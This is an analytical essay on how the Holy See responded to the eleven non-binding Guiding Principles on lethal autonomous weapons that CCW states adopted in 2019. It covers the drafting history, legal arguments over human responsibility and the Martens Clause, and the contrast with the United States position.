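# The Holy See's response to the eleven Guiding Principles on autonomous weapons

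## The eleven Guiding Principles and how they were adopted

The Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems are eleven short, non-binding statements that governments adopted in Geneva in November 2019. They concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states still dispute the definition. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a subject of international law and conducts its own diplomacy. By 2019 its Geneva mission had already asked for a ban on these weapons. It agrees with the principles' central idea, that humans must stay responsible for the use of weapons, but holds that only binding law can ensure this.

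### The convention and the Holy See's place in it

The governments acted as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Most of its rules on weapons are in annexed protocols, each covering a particular kind, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. When a new weapon causes concern, the parties can negotiate a new protocol, which binds the states that accept it. The parties, formally called High Contracting Parties, meet every year. About every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, which can set new mandates.

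The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* (Acheson, 2019) describes the rule as giving every state "an absolute veto over each and every decision". Ray Acheson, who followed the 2019 talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wants a ban and writes as a campaigner, but the description is fair. Any text the parties adopt must be acceptable both to the states seeking a treaty and to the states opposed to any new rule.

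Informal talks on autonomous weapons began under the CCW in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. According to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, the group consists of all the High Contracting Parties rather than a panel of specialists, and other states, international organisations, civil society groups and academics may attend. The group works by consensus and can only make recommendations, while the meetings of the parties make the decisions.

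The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the United Nations since 6 April 1964, a status that the General Assembly recalled in the 2004 resolution reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. In the CCW, however, it is a full party with the same formal standing as Russia or the United States, including the power to withhold consensus. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* lists its accession on 22 July 1997 and the treaty's entry into force for it on 22 January 1998. The Holy See itself has given the date of accession as 16 June 1997, perhaps the day it signed the instrument rather than the day it deposited it.

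The Holy See has previously accepted texts under the convention while saying it wanted stronger ones. When it joined in 1997, it described the convention and its protocols as important, but called the changes states had made to the mines protocol "insufficient and inadequate" and asked for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. In 2005 its representative, Silvano Maria Tomasi, told the parties that it would ratify the new protocol on explosive remnants of war, although "it would have preferred a stronger instrument" (Holy See, 2005). Both of those texts were binding, unlike the Guiding Principles.

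### From ten principles to eleven

The first version of the principles dates from 2018, when the GGE met for ten days under Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten provisional points of agreement among the delegations under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles".

In 2019 Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia took over as chair. He had seven official days of meetings and added three informal ones. According to his summary, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), in May he arranged his draft conclusions as sub-points under the ten existing principles, and in June he put forward some of the conclusions as possible new principles. The year's talks produced one new principle, now principle (c), on human-machine interaction.

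In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the new principle reflected growing attention to human control over these weapons. However, the principle does not contain the phrase "human control". Most states used the term, but the United States and Australia objected that "control" could mean different and even contradictory things, and the United States preferred "human judgement". According to Acheson, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom fought hardest to keep the phrase out. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that it was removed as a stand-alone phrase from the group's final report at the insistence of the United States, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. Everyone could accept "human-machine interaction"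 because it does not imply that humans are in control.

The last session opened on 20 August. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the Holy See as a speaker that day in the debate on the draft recommendations, and in March on the challenges to the law of war. According to Acheson, Russia insisted on changes in every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations, and the delegates worked through them with the document projected on a screen. The meeting of Wednesday 21 August ended at 03:08 on Thursday with an agreed report, in which the group recommended dropping "possible" and adopting all eleven principles.

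The High Contracting Parties endorsed the eleven Guiding Principles at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. The text is Annex III of the meeting's final report, document CCW/MSP/2019/9. The parties negotiated that report in private and excluded civil society, a procedure that Acheson's *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019) calls unprecedented. The French version of the report, the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), lists the Holy See among the parties present but not among the speakers in the general exchange of views or in the debate on the GGE's report. Because the decision needed consensus and the Holy See could have objected, the endorsement is some evidence that the Holy See could accept the text, but not that it found the text sufficient.

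The late addition also moved the 2018 principle (c), on accountability, to (d), and each later principle down one letter. A statement made before August 2019 may therefore cite a principle by its old letter.

### The text

In an opening paragraph before the lettered principles, the states affirmed that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's further work. They also noted that the new technologies might pose challenges to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The eleven principles follow in plain words, with (b), (c), (d) and (i) quoted where the wording matters.

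- (a) IHL applies in full to all weapons, including any autonomous weapon that a state may develop or use.
- (b) "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this "across the entire life cycle" of a weapon, from design to use.
- (c) Human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms" and may happen "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon", "should ensure" that any use of these weapons is "in compliance with applicable international law, in particular IHL". In settling "the quality and extent" of the interaction, states should consider "a range of factors", including the operational context and what the whole system is like and can do.
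- (d) "Accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system" that falls under the CCW "must be ensured in accordance with applicable international law". One means is to operate such systems "within a responsible chain of human command and control".
- (e) A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.
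- (f) States that develop or buy weapons based on these technologies should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the danger that the weapons will spread or reach terrorist groups.
- (g) Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new technologies in any weapon.
- (h) States should consider using these technologies to uphold IHL and their other legal obligations.
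- (i) "In crafting potential policy measures", states should not treat the technologies as if they were human: the technologies "should not be anthropomorphized".
- (j) Discussions and measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies, or access to them.
- (k) The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject, given that the convention seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

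The principles do not prohibit any weapon or define an autonomous weapon. Principles (b), (d) and (e) use "must", while (c), the only one about how people and machines interact, uses the weaker "should". The word "control" appears once, in (d), as part of the military phrase "command and control", which refers to a hierarchy of officers and does not specify how much any of them can do about a weapon already in flight.

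The closest reading of the text from the time is Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Richard Moyes. Article 36 is a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, and it shares its name with the provision of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Principle (e) restates that duty and, in Moyes's view, adds nothing of value. Moyes also criticises (a), because no state had argued that IHL did not apply, and because by naming only IHL the parties left out human rights law, which matters when states use weapons outside armed conflict. Moyes traces (h) mainly to the United States and reads it as a political counterweight to the critics of these weapons. Moyes objects that (k) calls the CCW "an" appropriate framework rather than "the" appropriate one, which leaves anyone free to take the subject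 elsewhere.

The principles on responsibility fare somewhat better. Moyes grants that it was useful to affirm in (b) that accountability cannot pass to machines, though one might have taken this for granted. Principle (i) guards against a mistake that even opponents of these weapons make when they complain that a machine cannot apply the rule of proportionality. The rule is addressed to people, and a machine can no more break it than a rifle can. Principle (c) usefully ties human involvement to compliance with the law but leaves open how much involvement is needed and when. Moyes calls it "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". At the November meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the principle's addition (ICRC, 2019).

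Principle (b) uses both "responsibility" and "accountability" without defining either. Commenting on (d), Moyes distinguishes the two. A commander might be accountable for what a weapon did, because the chain of command makes the commander answer for it, yet not reasonably be responsible for it, because superiors had approved a system with too much freedom of action. The Holy See's own account of responsibility is relevant to this distinction.

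### What the text leaves states free to do

The states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", a phrase already present in the 2018 version. In diplomatic drafting, this means that accepting the text does not commit a government to any position in later talks. A government that accepted all eleven principles could still call for a prohibition or refuse to negotiate any new rules. It is hard to see how consensus could have held without such a clause.

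The parties' next decision fits this reading. In the same November report, they instructed the GGE to consider the principles, its earlier conclusions, and its legal, technological and military work as a basis for recommendations to the 2021 Review Conference. The GGE could also develop the principles further. Moyes also concludes from the opening paragraph that the principles are guidance for further work and "not an end in themselves". France and Germany attached the principles to a political declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states, without changing their wording or legal force.

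The Guiding Principles have no legal force of their own. A treaty or protocol, by contrast, obliges the states that join it, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong for which others can hold it to account. Where a principle restates existing law, as (a) and (e) do, the obligation comes only from that law. For example, a state that had joined the 1977 protocol but never reviewed its new weapons might well be in breach of the protocol, but it would not be in breach of principle (e).

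A state might build an armed drone that can circle for hours over a wide area and strike whatever its software identifies as an enemy vehicle, with nobody approving the individual strikes. The principles do not forbid the state to develop, buy, sell or use such a drone in battle, or require it to tell other states how much human involvement it thinks is enough. If a critic cites (b), the state can answer that the officer who launched the drone remains responsible. If the critic cites (c), it can answer that engineers and lawyers were involved during design and testing, since interaction may come "at various stages". Even if the state admitted to skipping the risk assessment in (g), other governments could reproach it for going back on a text it had endorsed, which would hurt it diplomatically, but they could not accuse it of breaking a rule that the principles had made. The state would act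 unlawfully only if it used the drone in a way that violated IHL, for example by attacking without distinguishing civilians from combatants, and that would be unlawful even without the principles.

A state may also renounce autonomous weapons in its own law, or join other states in a treaty outside the CCW, and remain consistent with all eleven principles.

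## What human responsibility requires

A state whose drone picks its own targets can apparently satisfy principles (b) and (d) by identifying the officer who launched it and the chain of command above. The Holy See agrees that a person must stay accountable, but it also holds that a human being must make each decision to kill, as a moral agent who understands what the decision means. The officer who launched the drone may be accountable for a killing without having made that decision.

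The Holy See developed this view in statements on autonomous weapons in general, some of which predate the principles. The passages quoted below do not mention principles (b), (c), (d) or (i), so every comparison with the wording of those principles is an inference.

### Why obeying the law is not enough

Archbishop Silvano Maria Tomasi set out the Holy See's position on 13 May 2014, at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in a speech that Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* gives in full. He argued that letting a machine decide to kill would create an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody could sufficiently answer for violations of the law. Others call this problem the accountability gap, since a weapon does wrongful harm and no person can fairly bear responsibility for it. His second objection would apply even if lawyers solved this problem. He considered an "ethical governor", software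 that keeps a weapon within the rules of distinction and proportionality, and said that such compliance, "even if possible, is not sufficient". He argued that decisions over life and death require compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable".

Tomasi said that respect for the law was "not optional" and that an autonomous weapon had to pass the same legal examination as any other. In an April 2015 statement published by Vatican Radio (2015), the delegation likewise called IHL necessary but said that it would be "insufficient" to approach the question through IHL alone.

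The mission gave its reasons in two longer papers, from 2015 and 2016, both in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's 2017 collection, *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. One reason is prudence, which in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases. An officer has to interpret both the rule and the situation, and must sometimes break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. The mission doubted that anyone could program a machine to do this. It granted for the sake of argument that a machine might tell combatants from civilians, but not that it could judge proportionality, which involves "unquantifiable concepts".

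That last claim depends on what software can do, and it is weaker now than in 2016, when software was far worse at open-ended judgement. Diego Mauri, a legal scholar who sat in the Holy See's delegation to the GGE but writes in a personal capacity, calls objections based on present technology "inevitably temporary" in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Tomasi's second charge does not have this weakness, because it applies even if the machine complies.

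The mission was more careful about accountability in its 2015 paper than Tomasi had been. It accepted that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the weapon into action, citing the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person. But it worried that the authority could always deny responsibility by blaming a computer bug, a design fault or jammed communications. In its 2016 paper, it added that commanders who expect to have this excuse may take less care to spare civilians. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that there is an accountability vacuum, because it requires only that responsibility be hard to prove, as it can be when a manufacturer and an operator blame each other after an accident.

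The 2016 paper also contains the Holy See's most exact account of human control. The mission proposed three measures:

- the degree and duration of human supervision;
- how far people can predict the machine's behaviour;
- how well they know the environment, including its boundaries, the people and things in it, and the events likely to happen there.

The Holy See considers control "significant" if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, if people know all the machine's possible behaviours, and if the environment is closed and fully known. Its mission gave the example of a repair robot in a nuclear power plant. The robot works within a clear perimeter and carries no weapon, but if it can reprogram itself, nobody can be sure what it will do.

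A drone that hunts vehicles over a wide area for hours would fail the third measure because no one can know who will drive into the area, and it would fail the first if its radio link went down. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty stretch of sea, with an operator at the switch, might pass all three. In 2015 the mission had asked for a ban on combining lethal force with a possible loss of effective control, but it did not object to autonomy as such.

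These measures do not quite meet Tomasi's demand. An operator who can switch a weapon off can veto an attack, but may let a dozen go ahead without having judged any of them. Mauri reads the paper as requiring meaningful control in each engagement, and counts a supervised weapon as uncontrolled if it works too fast for a human to react. His reading fits the Holy See's other statements better than the wording of the measures alone does.

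On 26 March 2019, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor in Geneva, told the GGE that removing human agency was a problem for ethics and also for "the foundation of law, including international humanitarian law", as McIntyre reported for Catholic News Service. His reason, which Mauri quotes from the same speech, was that legal systems rest on "the recognition of the human person as a responsible subject", someone whom a court can punish and oblige to repair the damage, and that people are responsible in this sense because they are free and rational. A legal rule needs someone who can understand it and choose to obey. If no such person is involved at the moment of attack, the rule has no one to guide.

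In August 2021, nearly two years after states adopted the principles, the mission went further by arguing that IHL itself requires human judgement. According to Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021), it told the GGE that the existing conventions call for "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment". It said that these depend on how an operation unfolds and that for them "the human person is irreplaceable". If that is right, a weapon that acts without human judgement cannot fully comply with IHL. This claim is independent of Tomasi's, that compliance would not be enough. The mission also maintained its moral claim that some conduct the law does not explicitly prohibit is still "forbidden by the dictates of morality".

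On 26 August 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, then the Holy See's observer in Geneva, responded to the GGE chair's draft, the "rolling text". *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024) says that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities". He borrowed a distinction between choosing and deciding from Pope Francis's speech to the G7 leaders that June. A machine makes choices in the sense that an algorithm selects one output over another. A person can also decide, and an ethical decision takes into account the likely outcome, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values.

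### A lawful killing with someone to answer for it

Mauri describes a case that can be used to test whether these concerns are only about blame. An autonomous weapon fires on an enemy combatant whom soldiers could lawfully attack. The attack respects distinction and proportionality, those in charge took the necessary precautions, and it is clear who is responsible for using the weapon.

Mauri does not apply the Guiding Principles to this case, but it seems consistent with them. The commander who sent the weapon out remains responsible for the decision to use it, as (b) requires. The weapon operated within a chain of command, as (d) suggests. No one broke the law, so there is no wrong to hold anyone accountable for.

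The Holy See would still object, because nobody decided to kill this combatant. The commander decided, perhaps hours before the combatant came into range, to release a weapon that would attack whatever matched a description. A soldier with the same person in view could have held fire out of mercy, but the weapon will hold fire only if something it was built to detect changes. Mauri concedes that this point about mercy has no legal weight, since no rule obliges a human soldier to spare a lawful target.

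The other half of the objection concerns the person killed. Jurkovič said in 2017, in a passage Mauri quotes, that to a machine a human being is "only a datum, a set of numbers among others". The Holy See believes that God made every person, enemies included, in his own image, and concludes that one may kill an enemy only if one has recognised the enemy's humanity. Others reach a similar conclusion without the theology. Mauri cites Kantian arguments about dignity and an appeal to *ubuntu*, an African idea that a person is human only through relations with others.

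Ordinary weapons pose a problem for this view. A gunner who shells a position ten miles away never sees the people there and spares nobody out of pity. If distance rules out recognition, the objection condemns most modern artillery. If it doesn't, a defender of autonomous weapons will ask why a delay should rule it out. The Holy See could best answer that the gunner, or whoever chose the target, has judged that these people in this place may be attacked now, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon has judged only that a type of target may be attacked. An anti-personnel mine is a closer parallel to an autonomous weapon, because it too kills whoever sets it off after the person who laid it has gone. The Holy See wanted a total ban on such mines, so its position is at least consistent.

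The Holy See's later statements keep the two demands separate. In New York in May 2025, the Holy See (2025) told the United Nations that human control over such decisions is "not only a matter of legal accountability, but also a moral responsibility". Pope Leo XIV also kept them separate in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, released on 25 May 2026. The American bishops' summary, the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, lists a clear chain of responsibility and human control of lethal force as separate requirements. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* reports that the chain must be "identifiable and verifiable". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the requirement that the decision to use lethal force "must remain under effective,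 self-aware and responsible human control". Principles (b) and (d) come close to requiring a clear chain of responsibility, but none of the eleven requires human control of lethal force.

### Whether the Martens Clause makes the objection law

Because a moral objection does not bind a state that rejects it, the Holy See has appealed to the Martens Clause. The clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by international law, including "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 as a compromise in a dispute over civilians who take up arms against an occupier. States have since repeated it in many treaties, including in the preamble of the CCW.

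The Holy See alluded to the Martens Clause in April 2018 and named it that August, calling it a "regulating compass" for the group's work. McIntyre reported that in March 2019 Jurkovič asked how autonomous weapons could respond at all to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

Mauri turns the appeal into a legal argument. The law of war has always limited how one may injure an enemy. Those limits rest on an idea of humanity that has grown over time, from the relief of suffering to human rights and dignity. States never wrote down that a person must decide on each killing, because until recently no one had reason to doubt it. Now that weapons can kill without such a decision, Mauri argues, humanity requires human deliberation in every use of lethal force against a person, and the clause gives that requirement legal effect even without a treaty. The argument covers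 only human targets, so it does not address systems that intercept missiles, for example.

Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can do this much. Many hold that it creates no obligations of its own and only helps courts interpret or confirm other rules. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view. Customary law normally arises when states follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Cassese argued that under the clause, less practice is needed and the belief counts for more. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned similarly in 2000. Theodor Meron thought that the clause could outlaw a weapon by itself only in extreme cases. Mauri goes further than either and holds that the principles bind directly wherever treaties and custom do not cover an issue.

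Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers whom Mauri cites among the critics, dispute that the law is silent. They say that the clause at most fills gaps in the law, and that autonomous weapons do not fall into a gap. Principle (a) could support them, since it affirms that IHL applies in full to these weapons. A defender of the Holy See would answer that the rules can apply in full without settling who must make the decision.

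A standard of humanity that changes with the times also risks being arbitrary. Mauri mentions, for another purpose, that a church council banned the crossbow in 1139. By Mauri's account, the ban reflected a chivalric society's outrage at a weapon that let peasants shoot knights, which makes it a poor precedent for letting the conscience of an age decide which weapons are lawful.

The argument is hard to sustain as an account of the law today. Mauri admits that no state or court has ever treated a weapon as unlawful because of the clause alone, and that agreement on what humanity now requires "still does not seem in sight". Mauri reproduces a list by the International Committee of the Red Cross of 33 states that have referred to the clause or its content in the debate, including France, Germany and India. But states mostly use it as a moral reason for making new law, and it is much stronger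 for that purpose.

### The American case for existing law

The United States considers the matter largely settled under the same principles. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (1 September 2020) starts from the rule that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Designers, developers, officials who approve a weapon, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions under IHL, and using a machine is no ground for excluding legal responsibility. For principle (d), the paper adds the ordinary means by which armies hold people to account: a clear chain of command, military discipline, the reporting and investigation of incidents, and training thorough enough for commanders to understand what a weapon is likely to do.

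On this view, Mauri's case is fully explained. Before launching the weapon, the commander had to consider how reliably it recognises targets, whether civilians might be nearby, how much military advantage to expect and what precautions were feasible. All of this is interpretation and prudential judgement by a person acting in good faith, though it takes place earlier than the Holy See would like.

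The strongest part of the American case is its list, under (h), of ways autonomy could protect civilians. Munitions can home in on the target a person selected, or destroy themselves if they miss. Sensors can make troops more aware of civilians, and better defences can reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. Some of these measures would prevent deaths that occur even when everyone obeys the law. If a weapon that chooses its own targets killed fewer bystanders than frightened soldiers do, then insisting on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths, and humanity would be an odd reason to insist on one.

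Much of this list is compatible with the Holy See's position. For example, a missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person carries out a human decision more accurately. But the United States also considers it lawful, under conditions, to use weapons that select and attack targets "the commander or operator did not know of" at activation. Its main example is a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, but it does not limit the claim to objects. This view contradicts the Holy See's position when such a weapon attacks people.

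The Holy See has part of a reply. Its 2015 paper responded to the objection that soldiers, unlike machines, commit abuses out of fear or revenge. It answered that an officer with serious training in the law and in human values can restrain the barbarity of war. That compares machines with a good officer, but the American argument only requires them to do better than an average one. The Holy See's reply from August 2021, as Catholic Review reports it, is stronger: "the end does not justify the means used to achieve it." On this view, even if autonomous weapons did save lives, that would not justify killing this way. The position is coherent, but its defenders should admit that it might lead to more civilian deaths. How many is unclear, and the American commentaries give no figures.

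The Holy See has the stronger argument in one exchange about accountability. According to the U.S. government, unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". This is legally sound for any weapon, since a soldier whose rifle misfires has committed no crime. But the Holy See's mission had predicted this excuse in 2015. The more a weapon does without a person, the more of its mistakes will look like malfunctions, and the more often investigators may find that everyone acted properly even though civilians died. Testing and investigation, which the United States recommends, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

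### Where (i) and (c) fit

Principle (i) warns against treating these technologies as if they were human, and the United States and the Holy See can both cite it in support of their positions. For the United States, machines are "not intervening moral agents", so the person who uses a weapon remains responsible for its effects. Balestrero made a very similar point in March 2024, saying that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot truly decide or be held accountable, according to Merlo (2024), in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*. The Holy See concludes from this that no one may leave killing to machines.

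An American critic could argue that if machines cannot decide, nobody has delegated a decision to one. On this view, the mission attributed a human ability to machines, contrary to principle (i), when it spoke in 2016 of their "deciding about our life and death". The mission's language has been loose; in 2015 it compared armed machines to psychopaths. Balestrero's distinction between choosing and deciding answers the objection. The weapon selects a target, which is a mechanical event, but no one decides that this person should die. The mission can therefore complain that a decision is missing without attributing anything human to the machine.

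Principle (c) is further from the Holy See's view. It makes compliance with the law the purpose of human-machine interaction, while the Holy See thinks human involvement matters even where compliance is assured. The American commentary on (c) recommends careful engineering, trained operators and clear controls for switching functions on and off. These controls overlap with the first of the mission's three measures, but careful engineering years before a battle cannot replace a decision made during it.

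There is no sign that the Holy See tried to change the wording. Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the speakers in the March 2019 debate on the human element and human-machine interaction, or in the opening debate on the draft conclusions that August. The nearest it came to commenting was five years later, when Archbishop Balestrero responded to the rolling text. He welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" and asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of both, which principle (c) had not provided either.

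## Whether non-binding principles are enough

The Holy See has left almost no record of what it thought of the Guiding Principles as a text. Reaching Critical Will lists it among the delegations that spoke on the GGE's draft recommendations on 20 August 2019, but no text of the speech seems to be public. The only account of it is in *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019) by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who spoke the same day for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Wareham said that the Holy See and a dozen states had "referred to the need to address ethical and moral considerations", and complained that the draft planned legal, technological and military work but gave little attention to ethics. The Holy See may have had the same complaint. If so, it was about what the GGE should do next rather than about any of the principles.

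The Holy See did not speak in the November 2019 debate on the GGE's report. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) also has no entry for it on the last day, when delegates argued over the final report. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) lists 28 written commentaries on the principles that governments and organisations sent to the GGE that year, including ones from Mauritius and the Red Cross, but none from the Holy See.

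This silence is weak evidence, since a small mission may have had other work. The inference that the Holy See found the principles insufficient rests on what it asked for before and after their adoption. In November 2018, when the GGE had drafted ten possible principles, the Holy See called for a prohibition. In December 2021, two years after the parties had adopted eleven, it called for a binding treaty.

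### Prohibiting a weapon before armies have it

The Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021), a Catholic research body in Geneva, includes one of the mission's earlier papers, "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", in a collection of the Holy See's documents. On 22 November 2018, Archbishop Jurkovič urged the High Contracting Parties to make "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as they had done with other weapons, according to Crux (2018), a Catholic news site. Crux gives the landmine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as examples, but neither fits well. States negotiated both outside the CCW, and the non-proliferation treaty does not oblige the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to disarm by any date.

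The CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers is a much better precedent. The parties adopted it in 1995, before armies had fielded such lasers widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it later. It shows that governments can agree by consensus to ban a weapon in advance. But lasers built to blind people were a narrow category, and armies could give them up with little loss while keeping lasers for range-finding and guidance. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and the leading military powers expect it to be very useful.

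Jurkovič wanted a quick decision to prevent an arms race and more inequality and instability. Catholic World Report's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes him calling precaution and prevention "the only options that will ensure a sound and lasting outcome". One argument for prevention is that once an army has bought autonomous weapons and planned its wars around them, its government has something to lose from a ban, and its rivals feel they must catch up. A government gives up much less if it promises not to build them before that point.

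Another argument, based on precaution, is that states need not wait for proof of harm before acting. The Holy See's mission gave a reason for precaution in August 2021, when it warned that these weapons could be "equipped with self-learning or self-programmable capabilities" (Catholic World Report, 2021). If a weapon keeps changing after it is tested, the tests are a poor guide to what it will do. However, precaution can also count against a ban. If some autonomous weapons would spare civilians, as the United States argues, forbidding them also risks lives.

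A preventive ban is also harder to campaign for because there are no victims to point to, whereas campaigners against landmines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost a leg. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) suggests that a lack of public outrage may explain why governments did not match the urgency of the first calls for regulation, between 2010 and 2013. The autonomous weapons of the time had raised few serious legal or ethical concerns.

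### What the Holy See asked for in December 2021

The GGE failed to agree on a way forward just before the sixth Review Conference. On 15 December Monsignor John Putzer, the acting head of the Geneva mission, told the conference that the Holy See was disappointed. Zengarini reports in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* that Putzer renewed the Holy See's call for negotiations on a binding instrument and for a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime.

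Putzer said that human supervision of weapons had to be "adequate, meaningful, and consistent", and he defined each word. Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL. Meaningful supervision means that the human person guides research, development and use even where no specific rule applies, which Putzer linked to the Martens Clause. Consistent supervision means that a weapon must never be able to act against the main aim or outcome that the people in charge have set for it.

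The demand for consistency is the most exact of these, and none of the Guiding Principles contains it. It would rule out a weapon that could rewrite its own aims, but not one that follows its instructions exactly and kills whoever matches a description. To exclude the second kind, the Holy See has to rely on "adequate" and "meaningful", which are nearly as open to interpretation as the wording of principle (c).

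Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had already recommended national moratoriums in 2013, as Blanchard and Goussac recount. A government can declare one without waiting for consensus, and it would stop weapons from being introduced while diplomats are still discussing them. But a government that opposes a ban has little reason to accept an international moratorium that lasts until negotiations end, because negotiations in the CCW might never end, and the moratorium would then amount to a ban.

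The Holy See also submitted a working paper to the conference, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, which UNODA lists under the title "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". The parties had used the phrase "normative and operational framework" for what the GGE was supposed to clarify and develop, so the Holy See was asking them to include ethics in that work. Balestrero cited the paper in a 2024 speech to support the claim that no algorithm can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement. Neither this citation nor Zengarini's report of the speech shows which weapons the paper would prohibit, which it would only regulate, or how it uses the Guiding Principles. In the same speech, Balestrero favoured identifying systems "wholly or partially incompatible with IHL" and setting prohibitions and restrictions accordingly, while taking wider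 ethical considerations into account.

### The case for building on the principles

France, Germany and the European Union treated the principles as an achievement to build on. In their declaration for the Alliance for Multilateralism, which Article 36 reproduces, France and Germany encouraged states to promote the principles' "worldwide application" and to work on "their further elaboration and expansion". They also called for "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework", so they evidently did not think the work was finished.

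The case for non-binding principles is fairly strong. After five years of talks, states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, yet the United States, Russia, China and the states that wanted a ban all accepted the eleven principles. The Stockholm institute SIPRI counted their adoption as progress. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) described "a trajectory of consensus knowledge of potential normative value". On this view, states can agree on more over time. The 2018 list had no principle on human-machine interaction, the 2019 list had one, and a later text might specify how much interaction is needed. Meanwhile, defence ministries can write the principles into their purchasing rules, and allies can ask each other how they apply them. Because accepting the text commits states to little, those whose weapons matter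 most are willing to accept it.

The Holy See accepts non-binding commitments for some weapons. In May 2025 it called on states to implement a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, and in the same speech it supported a binding prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons. It probably treats the two differently because hardly anyone wants to ban bombs and shells, so a promise to use them more carefully can achieve much of what people want. But the Holy See thinks that leaving a killing to a machine is wrong however carefully it is done.

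France and Germany's declaration also oddly omits human control. It asks states to ground future weapons in international law and "state-control", but a government can keep firm control of its arsenal and still let its drones choose whom to kill. Richard Moyes of Article 36 suspected a tactical motive, since calling the principles a political declaration let the two governments argue that they had kept an earlier promise to seek one. He seems partly right, because the declaration asks for more work but adds nothing to what the principles require.

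The United States and Russia resisted even wording that hinted at a treaty. In August 2019 the draft recommendations told the GGE to develop "normative and operational frameworks". *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson, 2019) says the chair kept this vague on purpose, so that some could read it as a treaty and others as political guidelines or less. The American delegation believed it could only mean a treaty and objected. Russia, which had already forced the year's talks down from ten days to seven, tried to remove the references to human control, ethics and morality. In November the parties settled on a mandate for "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" (quoted in Acheson, 2019). Under that mandate, a delegation could take part in good faith without ever going beyond considering an aspect of the framework.

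A respectable argument for this resistance is that if IHL already forbids every indiscriminate or disproportionate attack, a new ban would prohibit only attacks that are now lawful. Russia also tried to move the discussion from emerging technologies to specific weapon systems, and lawmakers do write better rules for weapons they can examine. A definition that is too wide would cover missile defences that nobody wants to lose, while engineers could design around one that is too narrow. Principles are also easier to revise than treaties, because states can change them whenever they all agree to.

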